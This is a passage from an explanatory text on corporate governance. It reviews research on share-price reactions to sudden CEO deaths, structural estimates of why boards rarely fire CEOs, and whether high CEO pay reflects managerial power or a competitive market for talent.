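3. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one:

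abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the return on the company's shares, M is the market's return, and a and b come from step 1. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, because news can leak or arrive late. A longer period would include more unrelated news.

Suppose a $10 billion company's shares normally move one for one with the market (a = 0 and b = 1). Its CEO dies, and the shares fall 3% on a day when the market rises 1%. The abnormal return is −4%, so shareholders have lost $400 million compared with what they could have expected that day.

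The $400 million is not the CEO's total contribution. If a CEO adds $1 billion to the company's value and the deputy would add just as much, the death should barely move the price. What the figure captures is investors' opinion of the difference between the CEO and the likely successor, after pay, together with the disruption:

shareholders' loss = years the CEO would have stayed × (extra profit − extra pay) + cost of the disruption

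Suppose the CEO would have stayed for five more years, earning the company $90 million a year more than the successor but costing $20 million a year more in pay. Shareholders then lose $350 million, ignoring interest, and $50 million of disruption brings the total to $400 million. But the company's market value could fall by the same amount if the CEO were no better than the successor and the disruption cost $400 million, and the share price alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

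### Small averages and large individual reactions

Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985) began this line of research with *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths*. They found little average effect on stock prices, but the companies' returns were more spread out than usual. Larger studies have since found the same pattern, including Nguyen and Nielsen's *What death can tell* (2014) and Quigley, Crossland and Campbell's *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (2017).

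| Study | Sudden deaths | Average abnormal return | Spread of reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 53 executives, including 33 CEOs | Close to zero | Wider than usual |
| Nguyen and Nielsen | 149 executives, including 81 CEOs, 1991–2008 | −1.2% over three days | 63 gains averaging 5.0%, 86 losses averaging 5.8% |
| Quigley and colleagues | 240 CEOs, 1950–2009 | −0.3% over four days | 100 gains averaging 5.9%, 140 losses averaging 4.7% |
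| Jenter and colleagues | 152 CEOs, 1980–2012 | −1.0% over four days | A tenth fell by at least 13%, a tenth rose by at least 11% |

The average is uncertain even with 149 deaths. Nguyen and Nielsen's 95% confidence interval runs from −2.63% to 0.19%, or from a loss of $263 million to a gain of $19 million for a $10 billion company.

The average is also a poor measure of how much CEOs matter. In an early version of *The Value of Independent Directors*, a study of 270 directors, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008) found that share prices fell by almost 1% when an independent director died suddenly. That is about the same as the average for CEOs, though hardly anyone would say an independent director matters as much as the CEO. The CEO average is small because large gains and losses cancel out.

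Share prices move every day, so some of the spread in the table would exist even if nobody had died. Jenter and colleagues measured the same companies' share price changes over an ordinary four-day period shortly before the death. A tenth of the companies fell by at least 6.1% and a tenth rose by at least 6.4%, roughly half as much as around the death. Losing a CEO therefore changes what investors think many companies are worth, raising some valuations and lowering others.

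Investors also seem to react more strongly to sudden CEO deaths than they used to. Quigley and colleagues measured the average size of the four-day stock price moves, regardless of direction. It was 3.0% for deaths between 1950 and 1969, 5.2% in the next twenty years, and 7.9% between 1990 and 2009. They conclude that shareholders came to see CEOs as more influential.

That explanation fits the second increase better than the first. Between the first two periods, the average share-price move after the death of a chair who was not the CEO also rose, from 2.4% to 4.4%. Shares may have become more volatile, since investors presumably did not come to see chairs as nearly twice as important. After 1990, however, the reaction to chairs' deaths stayed at about 4.3% while the reaction to sudden CEO deaths kept growing.

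### Deaths that raised the share price

If boards always employed the best available CEO at fair pay, a CEO's death would never raise the share price. A rise means investors prefer the likely successor, so they think the board should already have replaced the CEO or paid the CEO less.

*Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths* (Salas, 2010) provides the most direct evidence of entrenchment. Age and tenure were each only weakly related to how share prices reacted to a sudden death. But prices rose by 6.8% when the executive had served more than ten years and the company's abnormal returns over the previous three years were negative. Boards had kept these executives despite the poor returns. The sample included 195 CEOs, presidents and chairs, and far fewer would have met both conditions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact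 size.

Jenter and colleagues found a similar pattern among CEOs alone. Share prices fell an average of 3.4% after the deaths of CEOs under 59 and rose 4.4% after the deaths of those over 65. For founders, the fall was 5.9% and the rise was 7.0%. Age by itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since investors did not welcome the deaths of older CEOs who had served for less than the median of 14 years. Boards can probably still remove CEOs with these shorter tenures, so those who remain are more likely to be worth keeping.

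These results agree with Graham and colleagues' finding that share prices reacted better to the loss of powerful CEOs. They also fit *CEO tenure and firm value* (Brochet, Limbach and colleagues, 2019), which found that company value first rises with a CEO's tenure and then falls. The decline begins earlier in fast-changing industries, where a CEO is more likely to stop suiting the company.

The prospect of a takeover is unlikely to explain most of the share price gains after founders die. A founder's death might also raise the price even if the founder was an excellent manager, because heirs may sell a large block of shares to someone who wants to buy the company. However, Jenter and colleagues found that companies whose CEO died suddenly were no more likely to be taken over than similar companies.

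Later events suggest that investors had some idea of who was a good CEO. Jenter and colleagues followed the companies for three years and counted those that went bankrupt, closed or lost their stock exchange listing. Among the third with the worst share price reactions, the failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than at similar companies. Among the third with the best reactions, it was 5.7 points lower. Profits also tended to move in the same direction as the initial share price reaction. Some of this may be because struggling companies lose more value when their CEO dies and are more likely to fail whoever runs them.

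CEO and company characteristics explain less than 35% of the variation in reactions. Many older, long-serving CEOs were evidently still very valuable to shareholders, and a rule forcing out every CEO over 65 would remove them too.

### How much of the extra value the CEO keeps

An able CEO can bargain for part of the extra value they create. Nguyen and Nielsen tried to measure that part by comparing executives' pay with the change in share price when the executives died. They calculated each executive's abnormal pay, the amount above what a company of that size and industry would normally have paid that year, then multiplied it by the number of years the executive would probably have stayed.

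If shareholders and a CEO share the value of the CEO's superior skill, shareholders should lose more when a CEO with high abnormal pay dies. Among the 81 CEOs, each extra dollar of abnormal pay was associated with an extra 54-cent loss to shareholders at the CEO's death. The CEO therefore received $1 of every $1.54 of extra value, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 85%. For all 149 executives, the estimate was 71%.

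The CEO's share may be overstated here. Abnormal pay is a rough estimate, and random errors in it weaken its measured link with stock prices, which makes the shareholders' share look smaller and the CEO's larger. Differences in abnormal pay also explained only about 10% of the variation in stock price reactions to CEO deaths.

Nguyen and Nielsen also note that 42% of the executives' deaths raised the share price, and infer that these executives were taking more than they contributed. Some of the gains must be chance, since a company's shares beat the market on about half of all ordinary days. High pay cannot explain most of the rest. Where a CEO's death raised the share price, the average gain was 6.5% of the company's value, but the CEO's total expected future pay was only 2.4% of it.

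Jenter and colleagues came to a similar conclusion using pay records for 48 sudden deaths. The median successor earned 7% more than the CEO who had died, and the average change in yearly pay was only 0.05% of the company's market value. When investors welcome a CEO's death, they mostly seem to expect better management rather than lower CEO pay.

### Deaths that investors saw coming

An event study misses whatever investors already expected. Suppose a CEO's departure would cost shareholders $400 million, but investors know he is ill and think there is a 50% chance he will soon leave. The company's market value has already fallen by $200 million, so his death reduces it by only another $200 million. Quigley and colleagues found that the average price move after 1990 was 4.5% for deaths that followed a known illness or could otherwise have been foreseen, compared with 7.9% for sudden ones. Investors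 can partly expect sudden deaths too, particularly if the CEO is 80.

Illness may also hurt the company before the CEO leaves. Jenter and colleagues collected 297 non-sudden deaths, but found both an announcement of the illness and enough share price data for only 80 of them. Share prices fell by a statistically insignificant 1.0% when the company or the press first reported the illness, and rose by 2.1% when the CEO's departure became known. Investors may have thought ill CEOs were staying too long. They may also have been relieved to learn who would take over.

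*Do Markets Price CEOs Health Hazards?* (Gómez and Mironov, 2022) examines how investors in Europe responded to the risk that a CEO would die of Covid-19. In March and April 2020, companies whose CEOs were more likely to die of the disease had lower share returns when local infection rates were higher. Their shares then rose on good news about vaccines. Covid-19 was most dangerous for older people, so this result is hard to reconcile with the American finding that investors welcome the deaths of older CEOs. But in a crisis, a company may need even a mediocre CEO who knows the business.

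### Hospital stays in Denmark

When a CEO dies, a company loses one leader and gains another, so the two effects are mixed together. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, isolated the effect of losing a CEO's work by studying CEOs who were hospitalized. The company keeps the same CEO throughout but temporarily gets less work from them. The study combined hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012.

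CEOs' hospital stays significantly affected profitability and investment. The effects were larger for younger CEOs, at growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that depend heavily on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. Trouble at a firm should strain those executives too, so this makes it less likely that the CEOs fell ill because their firms were in trouble.

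Most of these firms were small or medium-sized, and a large listed company has more people who can cover for its CEO. The results also do not measure bargaining power. A firm may suffer badly when its CEO is in hospital for a month, but the CEO cannot demand much if the firm could find an equally good replacement.

### What the loss allows a CEO to demand

If the directors of the $10 billion company know that losing the CEO would cost shareholders $400 million, they should concede at most that much to keep her. That figure is already net of her current pay, so it is the most she could demand on top of what she already gets.

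A share price that barely moves when a CEO dies therefore has two possible explanations. The deputy may have been just as good, in which case the CEO had no bargaining power. Or the CEO may have had a lot of it and used it to take all the extra value, so shareholders had nothing more to lose. If the price rises, bargaining power cannot, in investors' view, be why the CEO was still in office.

A sudden death also differs from the departures that boards bargain over. A board that plans to dismiss its CEO can choose a successor first, so it should face less disruption. A CEO who threatens to leave for another company is probably more capable than average. Quigley and colleagues cite Hayes and Schaefer's finding that share prices reacted worse when CEOs left for other companies than when they died.

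Planned succession should reduce what the CEO can demand. Suppose the $10 billion company trains a deputy under whom it would earn $50 million a year less than under the CEO, instead of $90 million less. If the deputy is still paid $20 million a year less than the CEO, losing the CEO would cost shareholders $30 million a year for five years. If preparation also cuts the disruption from $50 million to $10 million, the total loss falls from $400 million to $160 million. Cambridge Judge Business School also concludes from Nguyen and Nielsen's work that companies should have good deputies, so that their value does not depend on one person.

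There is too little evidence from CEO deaths to confirm how much succession planning helps. In Nguyen and Nielsen's data, the share-price reaction was 2.3 percentage points better at companies with a succession plan, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Jenter and colleagues found that the median company named a permanent successor in 15 days, and that neither the speed of the choice nor whether the successor came from outside explained much of the share-price reaction. But a company may hurry because the death has done a lot of damage, which would hide the benefit of being prepared.

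Investors also have to guess who the successor will be, and they can be badly wrong. Quigley and colleagues found that after 1990, share prices moved by an average of 7.2% around the appointment of the new CEO, nearly as much as after the death itself. Some of that movement is counted in both figures, because about a third of companies name a successor within a week of the death. A board bargaining with its CEO faces the same uncertainty unless it has watched a possible successor at work, so a CEO who wants to keep her bargaining power has a reason to leave the deputy's job empty.

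## Estimating why boards wait to fire

Boards of the largest US companies fire about 2% of their CEOs in a typical year, but that rate alone does not show whether they fire too few. If every available executive were equally good, each dismissal would waste money and the right rate would be zero. If executives differed a lot in ability, and boards could spot the weak ones at once and replace them for free, boards should fire every CEO who was worse than the average successor. The finance professor Luke Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online journal, that the 2% has no benchmark.

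Private companies offer one possible comparison. Gao's *CEO Turnover-Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms* found that listed companies replace their CEOs more often than private ones, and that short-sighted investors seem to be part of the reason. Listed companies might therefore be firing too many CEOs. But private companies have different owners and boards, so the rate at which they replace CEOs may be no better as a standard.

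Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired*, built a benchmark by modelling a board that gradually learns how good its CEO is. He then calculated how costly firing would have to be for that board to behave as real boards do. This method, structural estimation, fits a full model of decisions to data to estimate quantities that nobody can observe.

### What the board knows

A CEO's ability, α, is the profit rate, relative to its industry, that the company would eventually settle at under that CEO. Neither the board nor the CEO knows α at the start. The board knows only how ability varies among candidates, and any successor comes from the same pool.

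Profits reflect a new CEO slowly. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value*, follows Taylor in this and writes the company's profit rate relative to its industry as

yₜ = φα + (1 − φ)yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is this year's rate, yₜ₋₁ is last year's, εₜ is luck, and φ measures how fast profits move towards the CEO's ability. Suppose φ is 0.2, and a weak CEO with an ability of −1% takes over a company that beats its industry by 2%. With average luck, the company still beats its industry by 1.4% in the CEO's first year and by 0.2% in the fourth. It doesn't drop to the industry average until the fifth year.

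A sensible board allows for what the CEO inherited. Rearranging the equation gives a signal, s, about the CEO alone:

s = [yₜ − (1 − φ)yₜ₋₁] / φ = α + εₜ / φ

Dividing by φ also magnifies luck. If luck typically moves profits by 3 percentage points, it moves s by 15 points. CEOs differ in ability by much less than that. According to Lyman's 2025 draft, *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, Taylor put the standard deviation of ability at 2.42 points.

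One year's profits therefore reveal little, and the board also considers such things as market share, unfinished projects and how the CEO spends the day. Taylor calls this the "additional signal". If z is the ability it suggests, the board's new estimate is

m′ = (pm + rs + kz) / (p + r + k)

where m is the old estimate and p, r and k are the precisions of m, s and z. Suppose m = 0, p = 10, r = 0.25 and k = 2. If profits suggest an ability of −8% and the board has no other news, its estimate falls only to −0.2%. If the additional signal also suggests −3%, the estimate falls to −0.65%, mostly because of that second, more reliable signal. This fits Taylor's finding that profits are a poor guide to which CEOs boards fire.

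### When a board should act

Because replacing a CEO is costly, a board should do it only when it rates the CEO far enough below a successor that the expected gain covers the cost. Taylor found that the average board behaves as if replacing the CEO costs shareholders at least $200 million.

Consider a company with $10 billion of assets whose CEO would otherwise stay for five more years. If the company earns 0.3% of assets a year less under this CEO than it would under an average successor, keeping the CEO costs $30 million a year, or $150 million in total. That is below the $200 million threshold for firing, so the CEO stays. If the shortfall is 1% a year, the total is $500 million and the board fires the CEO. The total reaches $200 million at a shortfall of 0.4% a year. These sums ignore discounting, which gives less value to money that arrives later.

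The threshold changes with tenure because a board that is unsure about its CEO has a reason to wait. Suppose the board thinks each of two CEOs costs 0.5% of assets a year, or $50 million, and that firing either one would cost $200 million. It has watched the first for ten years and is certain of its estimate. Keeping that CEO for another five years would cost $250 million, so firing is cheaper. The second is new, and is equally likely to be as good as a successor or to cost 1% a year. If the board will know which within a year, waiting costs $50 million on average, plus a 50% chance of paying $200 million for a dismissal then. The expected total is $150 million, which is less than the cost of firing now, so the board should wait.

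A CEO's approaching retirement weakens the case for firing. If the first CEO were three years from retiring instead of five, keeping them would cost $150 million, and the board should keep them until they retire.

Boards should therefore tolerate a lower estimate of ability in a new CEO than in one they know well. In Lyman's data, forced turnover still peaks early in a CEO's tenure, at about 4% a year. This is consistent with a lower threshold for firing new CEOs, because each result changes the board's opinion of them more, and that opinion can fall below even a low threshold.

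### From a firing rate to a cost

Taylor studied departures between 1970 and 2006 at companies on the Forbes list of CEO pay, and used press reports and rules similar to Parrino's to decide which were firings. Matching a model to data like these works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher picks trial values for the unknowns, such as the spread of ability, the amount of luck and the cost of firing.
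2. A computer generates thousands of artificial careers in which boards learn about their CEOs and fire those below the threshold.
3. The researcher calculates the same statistics for the artificial and the real companies, such as the firing rate at each tenure and how much profits vary.
4. The researcher changes the trial values until the two sets of statistics are as close as possible.

The firing rate can be used to estimate the cost that boards attach to firing a CEO. Suppose boards' estimates of their CEOs' annual contribution, relative to an average successor's, are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2% of assets. If boards fire the worst 2%, their threshold is 2.05 standard deviations below zero, or −0.41% of assets a year. At a company with $10 billion of assets and a CEO who has five years left, the board would tolerate a loss of up to $205 million, so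 it acts as if firing costs that much.

The estimated cost depends heavily on how much CEOs seem to differ. With a standard deviation of 0.6%, the same 2% dismissal rate implies a cost of $615 million. Undercounting dismissals has a smaller effect. If boards actually push out 5% of CEOs a year, as Jenter and Lewellen's work on performance-induced departures might suggest, the first estimate falls from $205 million to $164 million.

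### Real cost and entrenchment

The cost a board weighs when deciding whether to fire a CEO has two parts. The first is the real cost to shareholders, which includes severance, search fees and confusion while a new team settles in, and which reduces profits. The second is the directors' own reluctance, which affects their decision but never appears in the accounts. Taylor could therefore use company profits to estimate the cost to shareholders within the model, and he attributed the rest of the total to entrenchment.

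According to Knowledge at Wharton, boards acted as if firing a CEO cost $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was real. The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure, a minimum of $200 million. *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives* (Remesal, 2018) gives Taylor's total as 6% of assets, so $1.3 billion would fit a company with about $22 billion of assets.

Under the larger estimate, 6% of assets is $600 million for the $10 billion company, so even the CEO who costs $500 million would stay. If the real part is the same fraction of the total, it is about $140 million. Shareholders would then want to replace both CEOs, though they would barely gain from replacing the one who costs $150 million.

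The model predicts that boards would fire 13% of CEOs a year without entrenchment. At that rate, ignoring other departures, they would fire about half of new CEOs within five years, compared with about one in ten at a rate of 2%. Removing entrenchment would also raise shareholder value by a one-time 3%, if nothing else changed.

That gain is small for so many firings, and profitability would rise by only 0.5%. Weak CEOs would still do damage before the board recognised them, and companies would pay for replacements more often. Boards already fire the worst CEOs, so most of the extra dismissals would involve bad CEOs who were not among the worst.

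The assumption that nothing else changes is also strong. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Taylor points out that shareholders may knowingly accept a friendly board to attract a talented CEO. The model takes the board as given, so it cannot show whether they would be right to do so. Taylor also expects that fewer people would want the job if boards fired more freely. He cites research showing that when fired CEOs run another company, it is 90% smaller than the one that fired them.

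Taylor did not try to separate the possible causes of directors' reluctance. Directors may dread the stress of a succession or the loss of an ally, or they may care too little about shareholders. Research reported by Board Agenda suggests they might hesitate because outsiders could take a forced exit as a sign that the directors had failed to monitor the CEO. Directors may also fear being outvoted, as in Warther's model, and *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* includes a similar penalty for directors who vote to fire the CEO and lose.

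Entrenchment was lower after 1990, and in the larger half of the S&P 500 it was close to zero or slightly negative. Taylor suggests that directors of prominent companies care more about their public reputations. *Should more CEOs be fired* (Bloxham 2011) reports that Taylor also found that CEOs' performance seems to differ less at larger companies. In the simple calculation above, if performance differs less, the same firing rate implies a lower cost. Boards of very large companies may fire few CEOs because they would gain little by it, and the $1 billion average is a poor guide to those companies.

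### Where later studies put the friction

Later researchers have estimated related models. They too find that something substantial discourages replacement, but they locate it in different places.

Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, attributes the delay to switching costs in the market for CEOs. A company may outgrow its CEO, or shrink until it no longer needs such a talented one, but keep the CEO to avoid the cost of switching, which he estimates at 20% of the median company's annual earnings. The median company's value falls by 4.8%, about four times what simpler estimates of the switching cost suggest, because the company also loses money during the years it keeps an ill-suited CEO.

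Remesal did not sort departures into forced and voluntary ones beforehand. In his model, a company motivates its CEO with deferred pay and dismisses the CEO only after a run of poor results. He estimates a replacement cost of 3.4% of assets, or $64 million for the median company, which is about half of Taylor's percentage. At large companies, the cost was 4% higher where fewer directors were independent. At small companies, it was higher where more directors were independent, which loyalty to the CEO does not easily explain. Remesal thinks small companies may lack suitable replacements.

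Researchers who avoid press reports still have to decide what counts as a dismissal. Remesal's dismissal rate is only 1.2% a year, while Jenter and Lewellen, who also used all departures, attributed 4.4% to 6.4% a year to performance. The estimates probably differ because Jenter and Lewellen's definition is much broader, while Remesal's model requires a history of poor cash flows.

Celentano let the board choose its own independence and how closely it monitors the CEO. He counted directors as dependent once they had served more than nine years, even if they passed the usual test. In his model, the directors' personal cost of firing is

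c₀ + c₁(1 − i)²

per dollar of assets, where i is the independent share of the board. If i rises from 60% to 80%, the second term falls by three-quarters, but c₀ remains, because even independent directors dislike firing a CEO.

To match the data, Celentano needed both a high cost of firing and a CEO with very strong bargaining power. If the CEO takes most of the extra value in pay, the board gains little by monitoring, so it learns slowly whether to fire the CEO. Equal bargaining power would triple monitoring, raise board independence by 56% and increase profitability by 3%, while rules that set a minimum level of independence would do little.

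Family companies are an extreme case. Hamilton and co-authors (2024) extended Taylor's model to nepotism and, according to Lyman, found strong evidence that boards fire far fewer CEOs than is efficient. In the earlier *Family CEOs Research Brief*, Hamilton and three colleagues write that entrenchment makes the firing threshold harder to reach. They found that family successors are almost never forced out, according to WashU Olin Business School's *Koch Center research looks at turnover and firm performance among family CEOs* (2020).

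Lyman's own model adds how the board designs the CEO's pay. A board that can't credibly threaten to fire its CEO has to rely more on rewards, and he estimates that average pay would be 9.1% lower without entrenchment. His sample has 42,513 company-years and includes 1,260 forced departures. The cost of replacing a CEO was about 15% higher for boards with low independence than for those with high independence.

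| Study | Main friction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Directors' reluctance, plus a smaller real cost | About 6% of assets in total |
| Nickerson | Cost of switching, and the poor matches that result | 4.8% of the median company's value |
| Remesal | A single replacement cost, partly a lack of substitutes | 3.4% of assets |
| Celentano | Directors' reluctance and the CEO's bargaining power | Profitability 3% higher with equal bargaining power |
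| Lyman | Directors' reluctance, which also raises pay | Average pay 9.1% lower without it |

Celentano, Hamilton and Lyman all adopted Taylor's idea of a personal cost to directors, so their agreement that entrenchment is large supports him less than if they had started from different assumptions. But Remesal and Lyman used different models, and both found that the cost of replacement depends only slightly on directors' formal independence. Business ties between directors and the CEO therefore seem to explain little of that cost. Friendships could explain more, since many directors with social ties to the CEO count as independent.

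### Whether entrenchment is the right name for it

Any cause of slow firing that Taylor's model leaves out will look like entrenchment, but the model does include slow learning. Lyman estimates that about 40% of a board's initial uncertainty remains after 15 years. If that refers to the variance of the board's estimate, the first year's result gets a weight of only about one eleventh, and a CEO who falls 5 points short of expectations loses less than half a point in the board's opinion. The model's 13% firing rate already reflects slow learning, so slow learning cannot explain why the actual rate is 2%.

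The models could still be wrong about how boards learn. They assume that a CEO's ability never changes, but Jenter and Lewellen's evidence fits ability that changes considerably. If a CEO who is a poor fit for the company this year may be a good fit again in three years, a board has more reason to wait than Taylor's model allows, and his estimate of entrenchment is too high. The models also assume that boards weigh evidence correctly, but some of their apparent reluctance to fire may be poor judgement, like the overreaction to returns around zero described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

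Long contracts are another possible cause. *Managerial turnover and entrenchment* points out that a severance agreement adds an explicit cost to the board's decision. Taylor already includes severance in the $300 million of real cost, so severance cannot explain the other $1 billion. Counting it as a real cost could even lead him to understate entrenchment, because a CEO with a friendly board may negotiate a generous package that makes a later dismissal expensive for shareholders.

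A shortage of successors is a more serious challenge. In *The Market for CEOs*, Cziraki and Jenter (2022) found that large listed US companies choose from a surprisingly small pool. More than 80% of new CEOs are current or former employees or board members, and boards already know more than 90% of them. Companies hire another firm's CEO in only 3% of cases. Differences in pay seem too small to explain these choices, so Cziraki and Jenter suggest that boards value knowledge that is useful only at their own company and find it hard to judge people they don't know.

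In Taylor's model, a board can always draw another candidate from the whole pool. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets, and the only person ready to take over would produce annual profits lower than an average candidate's by 0.2% of assets. Over five years, that adds $100 million to the true cost of firing the CEO. Directors who hesitate for this reason are serving shareholders, but a model that assumes an average successor could attribute their hesitation to entrenchment.

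Boards may also have more candidates than they use. Private equity firms buy whole companies and control their boards. In another paper called *The Market for CEOs*, Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov found that 71% of companies in large US buyouts got a new CEO under private equity ownership. More than 75% of the new CEOs came from outside the company, and 67% were complete outsiders. Owners with a lot of money at stake were evidently willing to replace CEOs and hire outsiders.

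The comparison is rough, because the 71% covers the whole period of ownership and many buyers choose a company in order to change how it is run. A listed company that is doing reasonably well has less reason to risk hiring an outsider. Still, the buyouts show that a company can replace its CEO even when it lacks internal candidates, so the small pool that Cziraki and Jenter found is probably partly the boards' choice.

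Celentano and Mello (2024) found that succession plans reduce the real cost of replacing a CEO and help boards judge new CEOs more accurately, especially insiders. Yet boards behave as if the plans themselves were costly. Celentano and Mello estimate that making plans compulsory would raise shareholder value by 3%, the same gain that Taylor predicts from ending entrenchment. They also found that more companies adopted plans, and handled successions better, after the SEC changed its policy on succession planning in 2009.

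The CEO may have reasons to keep the cost of replacement high. *Succession* (Geelen and Hajda, 2024) models a board that learns about both the CEO and a designated successor, whom the CEO can sabotage. Sabotage can protect the CEO by leaving the board with a worse alternative, but it can also get the CEO fired. When it works, directors who keep the CEO may be making the best choice available. An estimate that takes the available successors as given would then treat the effect of the CEO's sabotage as a real cost of replacement.

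## Whether high CEO pay reflects power or market value

A CEO who is hard to replace can ask for both higher pay and friendlier directors. But high pay does not prove that a CEO is hard to replace, because directors who depend on the CEO may be giving away shareholders' money.

### Directors who depend on the CEO

Companies use pay to reduce the conflict of interest between CEOs and shareholders. Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, argue that this conflict also shapes CEO pay, because the directors who set it are not independent enough of the CEO. Economists call this the managerial power view.

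Core, Guay and Thomas summarise the argument in *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, a review of Bebchuk and Fried's later book. Managers have a large say in who becomes a director, so directors feel beholden to them, and weak compensation committees do little to protect the company in pay negotiations. CEOs end up with too much pay and too little incentive to perform. The only limit is "outrage", the criticism directors and the CEO would face if the pay looked indefensible.

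If outrage is what limits CEO pay, CEOs should prefer pay that outsiders find hard to see or value. A pension promise, a low-interest loan or a consulting contract after retirement may cost shareholders as much as an extra $1 million in salary but attract less attention, because it is harder to spot and compare. Bebchuk and Fried think this explains why companies offered such benefits, why they made payments to departing executives, and why boards hired pay consultants, whose reports can make a generous package look normal.

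CEOs with co-opted or socially connected boards are paid more, which fits the view that high CEO pay reflects power. But an exceptional CEO might get both higher pay and a friendlier board, so researchers have looked for features of pay that a strict board would avoid.

### Pay for luck

Suppose an oil company's CEO holds options to buy a million shares at $50 each, the current share price. The price of oil rises, every oil company's shares gain 40%, and the CEO makes $20 million without outperforming any competitor. A board that wanted to reward only skill could have raised the exercise price in line with the industry's share prices, to $70, and the CEO would have made nothing.

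In 2001, Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether CEOs are paid for luck. They separated luck from the rest of a company's performance, much as researchers do when they study dismissals, and found that CEO pay responded to luck about as much as to performance in general. Pay responded less to luck at better-governed companies.

Paying for luck is not always a mistake, however. When oil is expensive, good management of an oil company is worth more, and rival companies will offer more for it. A strict board might then have to raise its CEO's pay to match. By the same logic, pay should fall when luck is bad. Later studies seemed to show that it didn't fall as much, which looked like better evidence of managerial power. They estimated an equation of the form

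pay = a + b × luck + c × luck × bad + controls

where "bad" is 1 if luck was negative and 0 if not. If b is $50,000 for each percentage point of return and c is −$30,000, ten points of good luck earn the CEO $500,000, but ten points of bad luck cost only $200,000.

In *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020) found no such asymmetry. The test requires at least 17 choices, such as how to measure pay and which companies to compare, and they tried more than 200 combinations on data from 1992 to 2014. Fewer than 3% gave a negative c that was statistically significant even at the 10% level. They could reproduce the earlier finding, but it disappeared after small changes to the method and did not hold for 2002 to 2014. It also did not appear at companies with weak governance, long-serving CEOs or co-opted boards, where managerial power should be greatest.

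This removes one popular argument for the managerial power view. It doesn't show that boards filter out luck, since the result would be the same if pay rose and fell equally with luck. Daniel and colleagues add that any overpayment must come about in another way, and that their result doesn't mean companies design pay well.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

A board can also overpay its CEO, while truthfully saying that it paid for performance, by choosing the performance measure after seeing the results. Suppose a company judges its CEO on profits and share returns, and each is equally likely to finish 10 points above or below target, independently of the other. If the board always gives them equal weight, the CEO's average score is zero. If it uses only the better result each year, the CEO scores +10 in three cases out of four and −10 in the fourth, for an average of +5.

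Morse, Nanda and Seru reported in 2011 that powerful CEOs at US companies got their boards to put more weight, when setting pay, on whichever performance measure had turned out better. Companies that did more of this went on to perform worse, which would be surprising if their boards were changing the weights for good reasons, such as a new law that made an old sales target meaningless.

### A market for talent

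The main rival explanation is that companies compete for talented CEOs, and large companies can afford to pay more because a CEO's talent affects more money there. Gabaix and Landier (2008) expressed this idea as a formula in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*

Rank companies from the largest (n = 1) downwards, and CEOs from the most talented downwards. A CEO who raises a company's value by 1% adds $100 million at a $10 billion company and $1 billion at a $100 billion one. The larger company can therefore always outbid the smaller one, so in the model the best CEO runs the largest company, the second-best runs the second largest, and so on. Each company must pay its CEO just enough more than the next CEO down earns to reflect the extra value:

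extra pay = C × company value × extra talent

C measures how strongly talent affects a company's value. Gabaix and Landier then need to know how company values and talent vary with rank. Large companies' values roughly follow A/n, where A is the value of the largest, so the tenth largest company is worth a tenth as much as the largest. For most standard distributions, the talent gap between neighbouring CEOs at the top follows a simple pattern, and the version that best fits the data is B/n^(1/3), where B is a constant. Each step in pay is then

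C × (A/n) × (B/n^(1/3)) = ABC / n^(4/3)

Adding up the steps from the bottom to rank n gives pay of about 3ABC / n^(1/3). Replacing the rank with the company's value leads to the main formula:

w = D × R^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

- w is the CEO's yearly pay.
- S is the market value of the CEO's own company, including its debt.
- R is the value of a reference company, for which Gabaix and Landier use the 250th largest.
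- D is a constant that depends on C and on how quickly talent falls off around the reference company's rank.

Suppose the reference company is worth $20 billion and pays its CEO $10 million. A company worth $160 billion is eight times as large, so it pays 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much, or $20 million. If every company doubles in value, both R and S double, and so does every CEO's pay, because 2^(2/3) × 2^(1/3) = 2. If only the larger company doubles in value, its CEO's pay rises by about 26%, to about $25 million, because 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

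In the model, the market pays for perceived talent, and a company that has doubled in size pays more because it can now attract a better CEO. The 26% figure therefore does not mean that CEOs can raise their own pay by buying other companies.

Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th-best CEO with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, or $3.2 million at a $20 billion company and $160 million at a $1 trillion company. The best CEO can therefore earn more than six times as much as the 250th while being only slightly better. Share prices often move by several percent when a CEO dies suddenly, so investors seem to think that individual CEOs matter far more than this estimate implies.

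### How well the formula fits

US CEO pay rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did the market value of large companies. Gabaix and Landier's formula, which ties CEO pay to the market value of large companies, can therefore explain the whole increase without any change in how boards behave. They argue that if managerial power had caused the whole increase, the average CEO would be taking about 80% of their pay from shareholders, which they find implausible.

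They also tested the formula on the 1,000 largest US companies between 1992 and 2004. Pay varied with the company's own value to the power 0.37 and with the reference company's value to the power 0.72, close to the predicted one-third and two-thirds. Weak shareholder rights mattered much less than company value. A CEO earned about 6% more if the company had 2.6 more of the provisions in the G-Index (one standard deviation), and about 29% more if the company was worth twice as much.

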